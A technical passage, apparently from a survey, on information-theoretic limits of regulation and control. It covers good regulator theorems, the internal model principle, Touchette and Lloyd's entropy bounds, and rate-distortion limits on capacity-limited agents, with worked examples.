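A regulator that must act optimally on enough different tasks needs a minimum amount of memory. If its observations can lead to eight different posteriors, a memory with four configurations is too small for it to act optimally on every task. The minimum depends on how many posteriors the regulator could reach, not on how large the world is. A sensor with eight readings yields at most eight posteriors, so three bits of memory are enough even in a world with 40 bits of entropy. This result therefore doesn't support the common belief that an agent must contain a model as large as its world.

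Two of Wentworth's conditions are hard to meet. The agent must perform optimally, and it must use the smallest possible memory. An agent that only has to do fairly well could merge similar posteriors, and one with spare memory could store the raw observation and never form anything like a posterior. One reader of his post concluded that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build internal models of their environments. W can be any uncertain fact, including the environment law. If M is a network's trained weights, most of what they store will concern the law, because the present state changes after training ends. But training guarantees neither exact optimality nor the smallest possible memory, so the theorem gives a reason to expect neural networks to build such models but doesn't prove that they will.

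### The internal model principle

The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976, is a related result about feedback control. A house that loses heat at a steady rate needs a heater that keeps running at the right power even when the temperature error is zero. The error signal can't supply that power setting, so the controller must store it, for example as a running total of past errors. If the disturbance follows a regular cycle, the controller must generate a matching cycle. Thobani sets out a general version from 2018. It assumes that the states of the controller and the controlled system are functions of the disturbance's state, and that an observer could work out the disturbance's initial state from the controller's full history. It also assumes that regulation eventually becomes perfect and that the controller then runs on its own. Under these assumptions,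 the controller's changes mirror those of the disturbance, and different disturbance states correspond to different controller states, whereas Conant and Ashby's function can merge states. A disturbance that keeps cycling through n states therefore needs a controller with at least n states. Because the principle also concerns how the disturbance changes, it is partly a result about the environment's law.

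The theorem's assumptions already contain much of this conclusion. A reader of *The Internal Model Principle: A Straightforward Explanation* remarked that the theorem seems to assume what it proves. Its author largely agreed, but replied that the interesting claim is that working controllers naturally satisfy the assumptions.

Thobani argues that things without models also satisfy these assumptions. As a bicycle with a suspension spring crosses uneven ground, the spring's length corresponds one-to-one to the ground's height. He supposes that the ground gradually levels out, so regulation eventually becomes perfect, and checks that all the assumptions hold. But the spring carries information about the ground only because the ground is pressing on it, so no one could remove the spring and use it to predict the terrain.

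Thobani argues that the principle still admits a rock on a beach, even if we require that the disturbance stop affecting the controller once regulation is perfect. Thobani adds that people who cite the principle in discussions of the brain don't check for this requirement. Suppose high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock far up the beach, and a low one drags it down to the seabed. The rock's position therefore depends on the first wave, and its radioactive decay indicates how much time has passed, so together they determine the height of every later wave. If we group the rock's states by the wave height that goes with them, the groups match the wave heights one-to-one.

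The rock is a weaker counterexample than the bicycle because it depends on that grouping. The clock never returns to an earlier state, so the same wave height goes with many different states of the rock. Fixing the controller's states in advance rules out the rock, because its state is then no longer a function of the wave. The spring passes this test. Thobani concludes that a genuine model must make predictions that an agent uses to guide its behaviour. The memory in Wentworth's last repair nearly meets this standard, because it stands in for an observation that is no longer available and the agent acts on it.

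### What an observer can attribute to any good regulator

Thobani wants a stricter definition of "model". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, keep a permissive one and treat the model as an observer's interpretation of the agent. Their theorem therefore covers every successful regulator, including those that see only part of their environment or regulate their own bodies.

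The agent and its environment are both deterministic and change in discrete steps. The agent's internal state m determines its action, the environment responds with a new state w and a sensor reading, and the reading updates m. An observer chooses a set G of good pairs (m,w). The agent is a good regulator if G has a non-empty subset R such that a system that starts in R never leaves it.

A thermostat is a simple example. Each minute the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. A sensor then reads "cold" at 19 °C or below, "medium" at 20 °C, and "warm" at 21 °C or above. The thermostat turns the heater on at "cold", turns it off at "warm", and leaves it unchanged at "medium". The goal is to keep the room between 19 and 21 °C. If the heater is on at 19 °C, the room warms to 20 and then 21 °C, and the heater turns off. The room then cools to 20 and then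 19 °C, and the heater turns on again. So R contains four pairs: on with 19 or 20 °C, and off with 20 or 21 °C.

The observer now reads R as a list of beliefs. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and when it is off, that the room is at 20 or 21 °C. These beliefs change in a reasonable way. After a minute of heating, a room that was at 19 or 20 °C must be at 20 or 21 °C. The reading "warm" leaves only 21 °C. The heater then turns off, and the belief for "off" includes 21 °C. It also includes 20 °C, which the reading had ruled out, but the definition allows an agent to forget. The new belief must only include every state that is still possible given the previous belief, the action and the reading.

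The proof shows that the two descriptions have the same content. Let B(m) be the set of all w for which (m,w) is in R. A system in R stays in R exactly when the new state of the environment always belongs to B of the agent's new state. This condition is the rule for updating beliefs. R lies inside G exactly when every belief implies that the goal is met, and R is non-empty exactly when at least one belief is non-empty. So an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can consistently credit it with beliefs about its environment under which it always expects to succeed.

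This is weaker than finding a model inside the agent, because much of the model comes from the observer's choices. If the observer decides that anything from 18 to 22 °C is acceptable, a larger R becomes available, and the thermostat with its heater on can be said to believe only that the room is between 18 and 21 °C, although the device hasn't changed. The environment in the theorem also needn't be the real one. A thermostat that would succeed in a thousand different houses can be interpreted in a thousand ways, each with beliefs about a different house, even though the device contains only a switch.

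Some of the attributed models are also trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its one attributed belief, that the world is in one of the states where the door stays open, never changes. By contrast, the beliefs of a detective who rules out suspects one by one depend heavily on the evidence found so far. Virgo and colleagues use this difference to explain why simple robots can seem to manage without models, since the models the theorem attributes to them may be close to trivial. They offer no way to separate the trivial part of an interpretation from the rest, and unlike Conant and Ashby they don't conclude that a designer should begin by building a model. Their theorem also requires success at every step, and they say that extending it to environments that involve chance is not straightforward.

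An agent with K internal states can have at most K different beliefs under any one interpretation, but each belief can be an arbitrarily complicated set of environment states. The agent doesn't have to store that set, because the observer describes it. An observer can therefore assign a doorstop, which stores no information, a belief that takes a billion bits to write down.

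## How much an observed bit adds to control

The gain from a regulator's information is how much better it performs than a regulator without any information could. Some regulation needs no information. A doorstop can hold a door open without detecting what pushes on it, and earplugs make a room sound quieter without carrying any information about the noise. Noise-cancelling headphones do need information about the noise, because they work by picking up the incoming sound and playing its inverse.

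Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on the difference. They called feedback control "essentially a zero sum game", in which each bit that a controller gathers about a system lets it remove at most one bit of entropy more than it could have removed without looking. Their first proof added an imaginary environment to the system so that the total entropy stayed constant. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gave a second proof that needs no such device. (They call blind policies open-loop and sighted ones closed-loop, as control engineers do.)

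Let W be the state before the agent acts and Y the state afterwards. The environment law p(y|w,a) is fixed, though it may involve chance. The theorem is

H(W) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(W;A),

where B is the most entropy that any blind policy could remove under the same law, from any starting distribution of W. Only blind policies with a fixed action matter for B because, as in Conant and Ashby's proof, picking actions at random never leaves less entropy than the best single action does.

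The proof treats a sighted policy as a collection of blind ones. Consider only the occasions on which the policy takes a particular action a. On those occasions the state has the distribution p(w|a), and the outcome has the distribution

p(y|a) = Σ p(y|w,a) p(w|a),

where the sum runs over all states w. A blind policy that always took action a would produce exactly the same outcomes in a world whose states started with the distribution p(w|a). No blind policy removes more than B bits, so

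H(W|A=a) − H(Y|A=a) ≤ B.

Averaging over the actions gives H(Y|A) ≥ H(W|A) − B. As in the proof of Ashby's bound, H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A), and therefore

H(W) − H(Y) ≤ H(W) − H(W|A) + B = I(W;A) + B.

Ashby's entropy bound is the special case of the theorem in which state and action fully determine the outcome. In that case, B is log₂ k if one action can merge at most k states. An outside observer who sees entropy fall by more than B can also conclude that the agent's actions carry information about the state, and that the amount is at least the excess over B.

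### Why the blind policy may choose its starting point

The proof depends on letting B range over all starting distributions, including ones that never occur, though this may seem too generous to the blind policy. The 2004 paper states this condition, which the 2000 paper omitted. A blind policy has to act on the distribution p(w), but a sighted policy takes action a only when the state looks suitable for it, so that action operates on p(w|a), which could be almost any distribution.

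Suppose the state is a string of five binary digits and the agent enters a five-digit string. If the two match, the outcome is 00000. If they don't, the outcome is one of the other 31 strings at random. Let the state be either 01010 or 11011 with equal probability, so that its entropy, H(W), is 1 bit. An agent that observes the state can enter the matching string and get 00000 every time, which removes the full 1 bit of entropy. An agent that can't observe the state does best by always entering the same one of the two strings. It gets 00000 half the time and a random other string otherwise, so the outcome has 3.48 bits of entropy, 2.48 more than the state had.

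B is the best blind result over all starting distributions. Here it is zero, which a blind policy achieves if the starting state is certain. The theorem therefore limits the sighted agent to 0 + 1 = 1 bit, which the agent reaches. If B were the best blind result from this starting distribution alone, the limit would be −2.48 + 1 = −1.48 bits. The agent removes 1 bit, so that version of the theorem is false.

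A policy that observes one bit can therefore reduce entropy by much more than one bit beyond the best blind policy for the same starting distribution. In this game the difference is 3.48 bits. Touchette and Lloyd propose measuring efficiency by dividing the entropy difference between blind and sighted outcomes by I(W;A), and they treat a ratio of 1 as optimal, but here the ratio is 3.48. The measure makes sense only where the best blind result doesn't depend on the starting distribution, as when every action shifts the state by a fixed amount.

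### When an agent reaches the limit

The proof replaces H(Y|A) with H(Y), which loosens the bound unless the outcome Y is independent of the action A. Touchette and Lloyd show that if every action changes the entropy by the same amount, an agent reaches the limit exactly when I(Y;A) is zero, meaning that the outcome gives no information about what the agent did.

One of their examples, adapted here to a boat, shows how an agent can waste information. The boat's distance from its intended line follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and the position sensor has an independent error with the same distribution. A reading then carries half a bit about the boat's position. If the crew correct by the full reading, they replace the boat's original error with the sensor's. The standard deviation is still 10 metres, so they have removed no entropy.

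If they correct by half the reading, the standard deviation falls to 7.1 metres, which removes exactly half a bit. The best fraction to correct by is P/(P + N), where P is the variance of the position and N is the variance of the sensor's error. After a half correction, the action doesn't predict the outcome, whereas after a full correction a large move to the left usually means that the boat is now too far left.

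For continuous quantities, B can be negative, because every available action may increase the uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd tested this case with the logistic map, a formula that replaces x with rx(1 − x) at each step and behaves chaotically for some values of r. At r = 3.7825, a small range of possible values grows by a factor of about 1.5 per step on average, which adds 0.59 bits of uncertainty. A controller that holds x near a target by slightly adjusting r therefore needs at least 0.59 bits from its sensor at each step.

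In simulations of about 10,000 trajectories for each of four targets, the spread around the target never fell below the theoretical minimum. Controllers whose sensors rounded their readings came close to that minimum. Controllers with noisy sensors stayed well above it because they corrected by the full reading, including the noise.

### A five-bit guessing game

A milder version of the string game, from a forum tutorial on the theorem, shows how far the limit can be from what an agent uses. A computer picks one of the 32 five-digit binary strings at random, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the outcome is 00000; otherwise it is the computer's string.

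A blind player should enter any string except 00000, such as 11111. The only effect is to turn 11111 into 00000, so the entropy falls from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who sees the first one or more digits can copy them and fill in the rest with ones.

| Digits seen, equal to I(W;A) in bits | Chance of a match | H(Y) in bits | Entropy removed in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/32 | 4.94 | 0.06 |
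| 1 | 1/16 | 4.85 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 4.64 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4.11 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.83 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Seeing the first digit lets the player remove only 0.09 bits more entropy than a blind player, while seeing the fifth lets the player remove the last 2.83 bits. So the limit of one bit of entropy removed per bit of information applies to the total, and a single additional bit of information can allow the player to remove much more than one bit of entropy. A player who sees the whole string and enters the opposite of every digit is like the thermostat with crossed wires, because the entropy stays at 5 bits even though the actions carry all 5 bits of information.

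In this game B is 1 bit, because an entry can merge at most two states, itself and 00000. An entry removes a full bit if those two states are equally likely and no other state can occur. So if a player removes 2.17 bits, the player's actions must carry at least 1.17 bits about the string, though the player who sees four digits actually uses 4 bits.

The tutorial improves on this estimate by using H(Y|A), which appears in the proof just before the step that weakens the bound. Given the four-digit player's entry, the outcome is one of two equally likely strings, unless the entry was 00001, which always leads to 00000. H(Y|A) is therefore 0.94 bits, and the minimum rises to 5 − 0.94 − 1 = 3.06 bits. But an observer who can record the player's actions alongside the computer's strings could usually calculate I(W;A) directly and wouldn't need the theorem.

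Testing the player on a different starting distribution is more useful. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, H(W) is 4 bits, and the four-digit player matches the string every time, which reduces the entropy to zero. The player must therefore be using at least 4 − 1 = 3 bits. In the harsher game, where a wrong entry produces a random string and B is zero, the same test shows that the player uses all 4 bits.

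### The password lock

Few agents want low entropy for its own sake, so the same theorem for expected utility would be useful. Suppose each outcome has a value, and a policy's gain is the average rise in value from the state before the action to the state after it. The average is over the state-action pairs that the policy brings about, so it can't exceed the gain from the best pair. A blind policy can achieve that gain if the starting distribution makes the state in that pair certain.

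So no policy, whether or not it uses observations, gains more than the best blind policy with the best starting distribution. The inequality holds even without the I(W;A) term, but it is useless. For a lock with an unknown password, it means only that nobody can do better than someone who knows the password. Measuring gain by the entropy removed avoids this problem, because a state that is certain from the start has no entropy to remove.

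Fixing the starting distribution doesn't help either, as an answer to a question from Wentworth shows. He asked how much more "optimization" an agent can perform for each bit it observes. In his set-up, the agent receives a random goal and tries to steer the outcome accordingly, and he measures optimization by how many bits about the goal someone could learn from the outcome. For example, let the outcome be 1 if the agent's one-bit action differs from a hidden fair bit, and 0 otherwise. The agent can't change the odds without seeing the hidden bit, but if it sees the bit, it can produce whichever outcome fits its goal, so one observed bit adds one bit of optimization. Wentworth conjectured that observing n bits never adds more than n bits of optimization.

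He then found a counterexample, building on suggestions from a commenter. A 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million-bit message. The agent enters a message and a guess at the password, and the message gets through only if the guess is right. A blind agent succeeds on average once in 2^50 attempts, so it gets about a billionth of a bit through per attempt. An agent that has seen the password gets a million bits through, so 50 observed bits have added a million. This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, because a message that gets through doesn't lower the entropy of the outcome.

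A different kind of limit may still hold. An agent that can't see the password can guess one and act as if it were right, so it has about 1/2^50 of the power it would have with the password. Wentworth concluded, informally, that each observed bit can roughly double the amount of optimization. Suppose a 1,000-bit message gets through only if its last bit matches a hidden bit. A sender that can't see the hidden bit gets about 500 bits through per attempt, and one that can see it gets 999. But doubling can't be the whole rule, because in the example with the one-bit action, a single observed bit raised the amount of optimization from zero to one bit.

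The lock's leverage comes from the environment law. The password is a fact about the present state, and it is useless to someone who doesn't know what the lock does. Another forum member estimated how much knowledge of the law such leverage requires. In that model, the world is a tape of N bits, and the law is a list of reversible operations on them. A description that lists every operation needs 4 log₂ N bits for each bit the lock controls. On a tape of about a million bits, that is 80 bits per controlled bit, or 8 million bits for a lock that controls 100,000. But the operations are all alike, so a description that uses a loop needs only 97 bits for the whole lock. These figures depend on which basic operations the world has. An agent can therefore have great leverage from a short password and a short description of the law, if the law is regular and the world already contains the lock.

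### Maxwell's demon and its blind counterpart

Wentworth's *Do-Divergence* compares each policy with a blind version of itself, which takes each action as often as the original does but ignores the observation. This avoids having to choose a starting distribution for the blind policy. The "do" in the title is standard notation for an intervention, which here cuts the link from observation to action.

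The bound uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions P and Q,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ (P(y)/Q(y)),

which is zero if they are identical and grows as P puts more weight on outcomes that are unlikely under Q. If P is the distribution of outcomes under the policy and Q the distribution under its blind counterpart, then

D(P‖Q) ≤ I(O;A).

The proof starts with the pairs of observation and action, which have the distribution p(o,a) under the policy and p(o)p(a) under the counterpart. The divergence between the two distributions is I(O;A). The same environment law then turns the pairs into outcomes in both cases. Passing two distributions through the same process can't increase the divergence between them, which is another form of the data-processing inequality.

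The post applies the bound to a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. A container of gas has a wall down the middle, and a demon opens and closes a door in it so that molecules pass only from left to right. Once they are all on the right, the gas can do work as it expands again, which seems to violate the second law of thermodynamics. The usual answer, due to Rolf Landauer, is that storing each bit increases the demon's entropy. *Do-Divergence* repeats an old objection that Landauer derived this increase by assuming the second law, and offers a bound that assumes no physics.

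A blind version of Maxwell's demon would open the door just as often but at the wrong moments, so the gas would stay spread over both sides. If the demon gathers all n molecules on the right, each resulting arrangement is 2ⁿ times as likely as it would be under the blind version. The divergence between the two distributions is n bits, so the demon's actions must carry at least n bits about what it observed, or 100 bits for 100 molecules. The demon can still watch only a tiny area around the door, because the bound applies to the information in its whole sequence of actions, not to what it knows at any one moment.

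Touchette and Lloyd express a similar limit in units of energy. For each bit it gathers, Maxwell's demon can turn at most k_B T ln 2 more heat into work, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The divergence bound also applies to the password lock. An agent that has seen the 50-bit password always opens the lock, while its blind counterpart opens it with probability 2^(−50). If we count only whether the lock opens, the divergence is 50 bits, which equals the information the agent used. More generally, if a policy always succeeds and its actions carry I bits about what it observed, its blind counterpart succeeds with probability at least 2^(−I). The bits an agent observes therefore limit how much they can raise its chance of success, but not how much success is worth.

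### Steering towards a goal

A forum post from August 2026 extends this comparison to agents that aim for a particular distribution of outcomes. The target g(y|w) sets how often each outcome y should occur in each state w, and it can have high entropy. For example, a good poker player with a fairly strong hand sometimes raises, sometimes calls and sometimes folds, because opponents could exploit a player who always did the same thing.

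The loss L(π) of a policy π is the divergence of its outcomes from the target, D(g‖P), averaged over the states. The post assumes that every variable has finitely many values and that the policy can't change the law or the probabilities of the states. Both the policy and the law may involve chance.

The baseline need not be completely blind. Let V be the part of the state that the baseline policy may see. The "blurring" of π is the policy that sees only V and takes each action as often as π does, on average, for that value of V:

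π̄(a|v) = Σ p(w|v) π(a|w).

If V contains no information, the blurring is the blind counterpart from *Do-Divergence*. The post's first theorem has the form

L(π̄) − L(π) ≤ I(W;A|V) + correction,

where I(W;A|V) is the information about the state that the action carries beyond what V already supplies. The correction disappears when L(π) is zero, so a policy that hits its target exactly must use at least L(π̄) bits beyond V.

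The best policy that sees only V does at least as well as the blurring. Its loss, L*, can therefore replace L(π̄) in the inequality, which then gives a minimum amount of information for any policy with a given loss. (The post also states a version with a sharper correction but doesn't prove it.)

In one of the post's examples, an agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home, and the goal is to go out suitably equipped. Suppose rain and sunshine are equally likely and V is empty. A blind agent can do no better than toss a coin between the first two options, so L* is 1 bit. An agent that chooses correctly 99% of the time in either kind of weather has a loss of 0.01 bits. Without the correction, the theorem would require this agent's actions to carry at least 0.99 bits of information about the weather. If the agent never stays at home, its actions carry only 0.92 bits,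 so the uncorrected inequality would be false.

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem doesn't show whether the successful agent looked at the weather. An agent that always stays at home fails every day, so its outcome has no entropy. B is therefore 1 bit, which is more than the 0.92 bits the successful agent removes. Measuring progress towards a goal avoids this problem because predictable failure doesn't count as progress.

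The author states that OpenAI's language models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol helped significantly with the proofs and that a human wrote the whole post. The zero-loss case is easy to check by hand because it follows from the same data-processing argument as the bound for Maxwell's demon. The general case has a longer proof, in which the size of the correction depends on several separate estimates.

B can be hard to calculate because it requires a search over all starting distributions. The post's second theorem shows how to calculate L* when the target is "fair", meaning that in every state, for every outcome the target calls for, some action can produce that outcome. There is then a best policy that uses only observations of V, and a simple procedure finds it. The procedure starts by giving all actions equal probability. At each step, it raises the probability of actions that tend to produce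 outcomes the current policy produces less often than the target calls for. With m actions, the loss after t steps exceeds L* by at most (log₂ m)/t bits. The author notes that this part of the mathematics is not new.

For example, suppose a blind policy labels pictures, half of cats and half of dogs. It can answer "cat", answer "dog", or accept an existing label that is nearly always right. The procedure starts with equal probability on each action and moves towards always accepting the existing label. The resulting policy is almost always correct, although it takes the same action for every picture.

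## The best performance possible at a given capacity

Some mistakes lose an agent more reward than others, so bounds on entropy and on the chance of success don't determine how much reward it can earn with C bits. Rate-distortion theory, which Shannon introduced in 1959 to study lossy compression, accounts for how bad each mistake is. Someone compressing a photograph wants to use as few bits as possible while keeping the picture acceptable. An agent with limited capacity has a similar problem, with an action in place of the compressed picture and lost reward in place of blur.

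Let U(w,a) be the reward for action a in state w, and U*(w) the reward for the best action in that state. The distortion is the reward the agent gives up:

d(w,a) = U*(w) − U(w,a).

The rate-distortion function is the fewest bits about the state that an agent's actions can carry while its average distortion stays at or below D. Its inverse is the lowest average distortion possible with C bits:

The rate-distortion function R(D) is the minimum mutual information I(W;A) between the environment's state W and the agent's action A over all policies with average distortion at most D. The distortion-rate function D(C) is the minimum average distortion over all policies with I(W;A) at most C.

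*On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) surveys work that uses both forms to study agents. *Look-Ahead Relevant Information* (Van Dijk and Polani, 2011) calls the first quantity relevant information. An animal crossing a forest needs to know where the trees are but not their colour, so the colours add nothing to R(D).

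D(C) is a true limit because the minimum covers every possible policy, and the data-processing inequality keeps I(W;A) at or below C. Spreading capacity unevenly over many decisions doesn't help either. Suppose an agent faces n independent states with the same distribution and has nC bits for all of them. If Dᵢ is its distortion on decision i and D̄ is the average, then

nC ≥ I(W₁…Wₙ; A₁…Aₙ) ≥ Σ I(Wᵢ;Aᵢ) ≥ Σ R(Dᵢ) ≥ n R(D̄).

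The second inequality holds because the states are independent, and the third follows from the definition of R. The last holds because R is convex. R is convex because an agent that picks at random between two policies has the average of their distortions, and its actions carry at most the average of their information. So R(D̄) ≤ C, and therefore D̄ ≥ D(C).

### Matching n fair bits

Let the state be n tosses of a fair coin. The agent must name every toss, and its distortion is the fraction e that it gets wrong. For a single toss, someone who knows the agent's answer and also learns whether it was wrong can work out the toss. H(W|A) is therefore at most the uncertainty about whether the answer was wrong, which is the binary entropy

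h(e) = e log₂ (1/e) + (1 − e) log₂ (1/(1 − e)).

This gives I(W;A) ≥ 1 − h(e). An agent that gives the right answer except for random errors at rate e carries exactly that much, so R(e) = 1 − h(e). With C bits for n tosses, the lowest possible error rate solves

1 − h(e) = C/n.

An agent could instead copy as many tosses as its capacity allows and guess the rest, but this wastes capacity:

| Bits per toss, C/n | Lowest possible error rate | Error rate from copying and guessing |
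| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.316 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.441 | 0.495 |

The first fraction of a bit about a toss improves accuracy the most, but copying uses a whole bit to make one toss certain. When C/n is small, the best agent beats guessing by about 0.59 √(C/n), while an agent that copies beats it by half of C/n. At a hundredth of a bit per toss, the best agent's advantage over guessing is nearly twelve times the copying agent's.

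An agent can get close to the limit by using a long list of random n-digit strings. It finds the string closest to the actual tosses, stores that string's position in the list, and answers with the string. A random string has an error rate of e or less with probability roughly 2^(−n(1 − h(e))). The list therefore needs about 2^(n(1 − h(e))) strings to be likely to contain one that close, and storing a position takes n(1 − h(e)) bits. With 1,000 tosses and 100 bits, the closest string has about 316 wrong digits. The list is part of the policy and carries no information about the tosses, so C doesn't include it, even though no physical memory could hold 2^100 strings.

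Error rates for short sequences are well above the limit. With one bit for three tosses, an agent can store which side came up more often and guess that side for all three, for an error rate of 0.25. Copying one toss gives 0.33, and the limit is 0.17. With four bits for seven tosses, the agent can use the Hamming code, a list of 16 strings chosen so that any sequence of seven tosses differs from one of them in at most one place. Its error rate is 0.125, compared with 0.21 for copying and a limit of 0.088. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) states the general theorem that any rate above R(D) can bring distortion as close to D as desired if the blocks are long enough.

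An agent that codes many decisions together must know about all the states before it acts on the first. *Subjective Distortion* (2026) makes this idealisation explicit with an imaginary genie that gives the agent nR bits about n states at the start. An agent that meets its states one at a time doesn't get this information in advance, and the next section covers limits per time step. Coding is unnecessary if the agent's noise happens to suit the task. For example, a sensor that misreads each coin toss 11% of the time passes half a bit per toss, and an agent that copies its readings achieves the lowest error rate possible at that capacity.

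### Average information and the number of actions

A cap on I(W;A) limits an average, and it can be much looser than a cap on the number of actions. Suppose the state has 2^20 equally likely values, the agent earns one point for naming the state exactly, and C is 5 bits.

If C limits only I(W;A), the agent can succeed about a quarter of the time. Its sensor could deliver all 20 bits on one occasion in four, and the agent could give a fixed answer on the others. Its actions would then carry 20/4 = 5 bits on average. The optimal success rate is slightly higher, at 0.29, and the agent reaches it by answering at random whenever it doesn't know the state. An observer then can't tell its guesses from its knowledge, so its actions carry less information, and the agent can know the state more often without exceeding C.

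If the agent instead has 2^5 = 32 possible answers, it can be right in at most 32 of the 2^20 states, so it succeeds with probability at most 2^(−15), or once in 32,768 attempts. D(C) still applies to this agent but is almost useless for predicting its performance. The two caps agree when the agent can pool its capacity across many states. With 5,000 bits for 1,000 such states, it could store 250 of them in full and would again be right a quarter of the time.

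### The best policy when information has a price

The best policy is easier to find if we subtract a penalty for information from the reward. Let λ be the penalty per bit, in units of reward, and let the agent maximise average reward minus λ I(W;A). Each λ picks out a point on the curve of reward against information where one more bit would add λ to the average reward, so varying λ traces the curve.

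Write π(a|w) for the policy and let q be any distribution over actions. The divergence of π(·|w) from q, averaged over the states, is at least I(W;A), and it equals I(W;A) when q(a) is p(a), the overall frequency of each action. The agent can therefore maximise

F = Σ p(w) π(a|w) [U(w,a) − λ log₂ (π(a|w)/q(a))]

over both π and q, where the sum runs over all states and actions. Hold q fixed and define

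π*(a|w) = q(a) 2^(U(w,a)/λ) / Z(w),

where Z(w) is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into F shows that each state contributes λ log₂ Z(w) minus λ times the divergence of π from π*. The divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy for that q. At the optimum q(a) equals p(a), and therefore

π(a|w) ∝ p(a) exp(βU(w,a)), with β = (ln 2)/λ.

The agent starts from how often it takes each action overall and shifts towards actions that bring high reward in the current state. The shift is larger when the penalty on information is smaller.

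The formula is circular, because p(a) depends on the policy. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm (1972) solves this by iteration. It starts with any q that gives every action some probability, calculates π*, replaces q with the action frequencies that π* produces, and repeats. Neither step can lower F. The procedure can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global, because mutual information is a convex function of the policy. Tishby and Polani also rely on this convexity in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*.

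For example, let W be a bit that is 1 with probability 0.2, and let the agent lose one unit for each wrong answer. At a price of 0.25 units per bit, successive rounds of the algorithm answer "1" with overall frequency 0.5, 0.24, 0.18 and 0.17, on the way to 0.16. The best policies at several prices are:

| Price, units of error per bit | How often the agent answers "1" | Error rate | I(W;A) in bits |
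| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.199 | 0.001 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.059 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 or more | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

### When the best policy is exactly blind

When the penalty on information exceeds 0.5 units of error per bit, the agent in this example always answers "0", so its policy is blind. This is because even the first small amount of information reduces error by only 0.5 units per bit, and later information reduces it by less per bit.

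A short calculation gives a test for any task. Once π is the best policy for a given q, F equals λ times the average of log₂ Z(w). Suppose the agent always takes action a₀, and consider shifting a tiny share of q to another action a. This raises F only if

Σ p(w) 2^((U(w,a) − U(w,a₀))/λ) > 1.

Since F is concave in q, always taking a₀ is optimal exactly when no alternative action passes this test. In the example, the sum is 0.2 × 2^(1/λ) + 0.8 × 2^(−1/λ). At λ = 0.5 it is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and for larger λ it is below 1.

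With a fair coin, the sum exceeds 1 at every penalty per bit, so the agent's best policy always uses some information about the coin. Even at a penalty of 10 units per bit, its error rate is 0.483 instead of 0.5. This is because neither guess is strictly better for an agent that can't see the coin. When one action is strictly best for an agent that can't see, and there are finitely many states and actions, a high enough penalty makes it optimal to always take that action.

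A small capacity doesn't by itself make it best for an agent to ignore the world. If the agent can get 0.1 bits of information about the unfair bit without penalty, it should use them, which lowers its error rate from 0.2 to about 0.155. So anyone arguing that small agents must ignore the world needs to show that using information carries a penalty, and how large it is.

A blind agent also shouldn't copy how often a sighted one takes each action. In the example, an agent that always answers "0" has an error rate of 0.2. Van Dijk and Polani suggest instead that if a policy prescribes some action in four states out of five, a blindfolded agent would do best to take it with probability 0.8. That would mean answering "0" at random 80% of the time, which raises the error rate to 0.32.

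These calculations assume that the agent's actions don't affect which states it encounters. In a longer task, an agent can reduce the information it needs by choosing where to go. Van Dijk and Polani give the example of following a well-trodden path instead of pushing through dense forest, where every step depends on the position of the trees. A value of D(C) calculated for the forest is not a limit for an agent that can take the path. To account for this choice, Tishby and Polani add up the information an agent will need over all its future decisions, just as standard methods add up its future reward.

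### Choosing what to learn

So far, C has limited what the agent knows about the state. Dilip Arumugam and Benjamin Van Roy apply the same theory to the environment law. In reinforcement learning, an agent doesn't know at first where its actions lead or what rewards they bring, and it learns by trying them. In posterior sampling, a standard method, the agent draws one law at random from those it still considers possible, acts as if that law were true for an episode, and updates on the result. The agent is then trying to learn the exact law, which may contain far more information than it could ever gather.

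Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, illustrate the problem with an agent that acts in N worlds at once. Every action takes effect in all of them, and the nth world pays at most 1/n per step. Posterior sampling keeps trying to learn all N worlds, however little the later ones pay. An agent with limited capacity would do better to learn the first few. (The small payments do add up, though: with 1,000 worlds, the first 100 account for only 69% of the largest possible reward.)

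Their algorithm treats the agent's current beliefs about the law as the source to compress. Before each episode, it works out a simplified law that keeps as few bits as possible about the true one, subject to a limit on distortion, and the agent then tries to learn the simplified law. One measure of distortion is the square of the largest error in the long-run value of any action. For an agent that can acquire only R bits, Arumugam and Van Roy bound the total expected reward lost over K episodes of H steps by

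√(ΓKR) + 2K(H + 1)√D(R),

where Γ is a finite constant and D(R) is the lowest distortion possible with R bits. The first term is the cost of learning, and per episode it shrinks as K grows. The second is the cost of settling for a simplified law, and per episode it never shrinks. More capacity raises the first term and lowers the second. Unlike D(C), this bound is a guarantee about one algorithm, and it doesn't show that the agent must lose this much.

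Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, limit how much information can pass from an agent's beliefs about its environment to its actions. Their simulated agent chooses among three actions whose average rewards it believes to be about −1, 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. It runs the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on possible environments sampled from these beliefs. When the penalty on information is small, the agent explores as posterior sampling does. As the penalty grows, it stops taking the action that looks worst, then the middle one, until it always takes the action that looks best.

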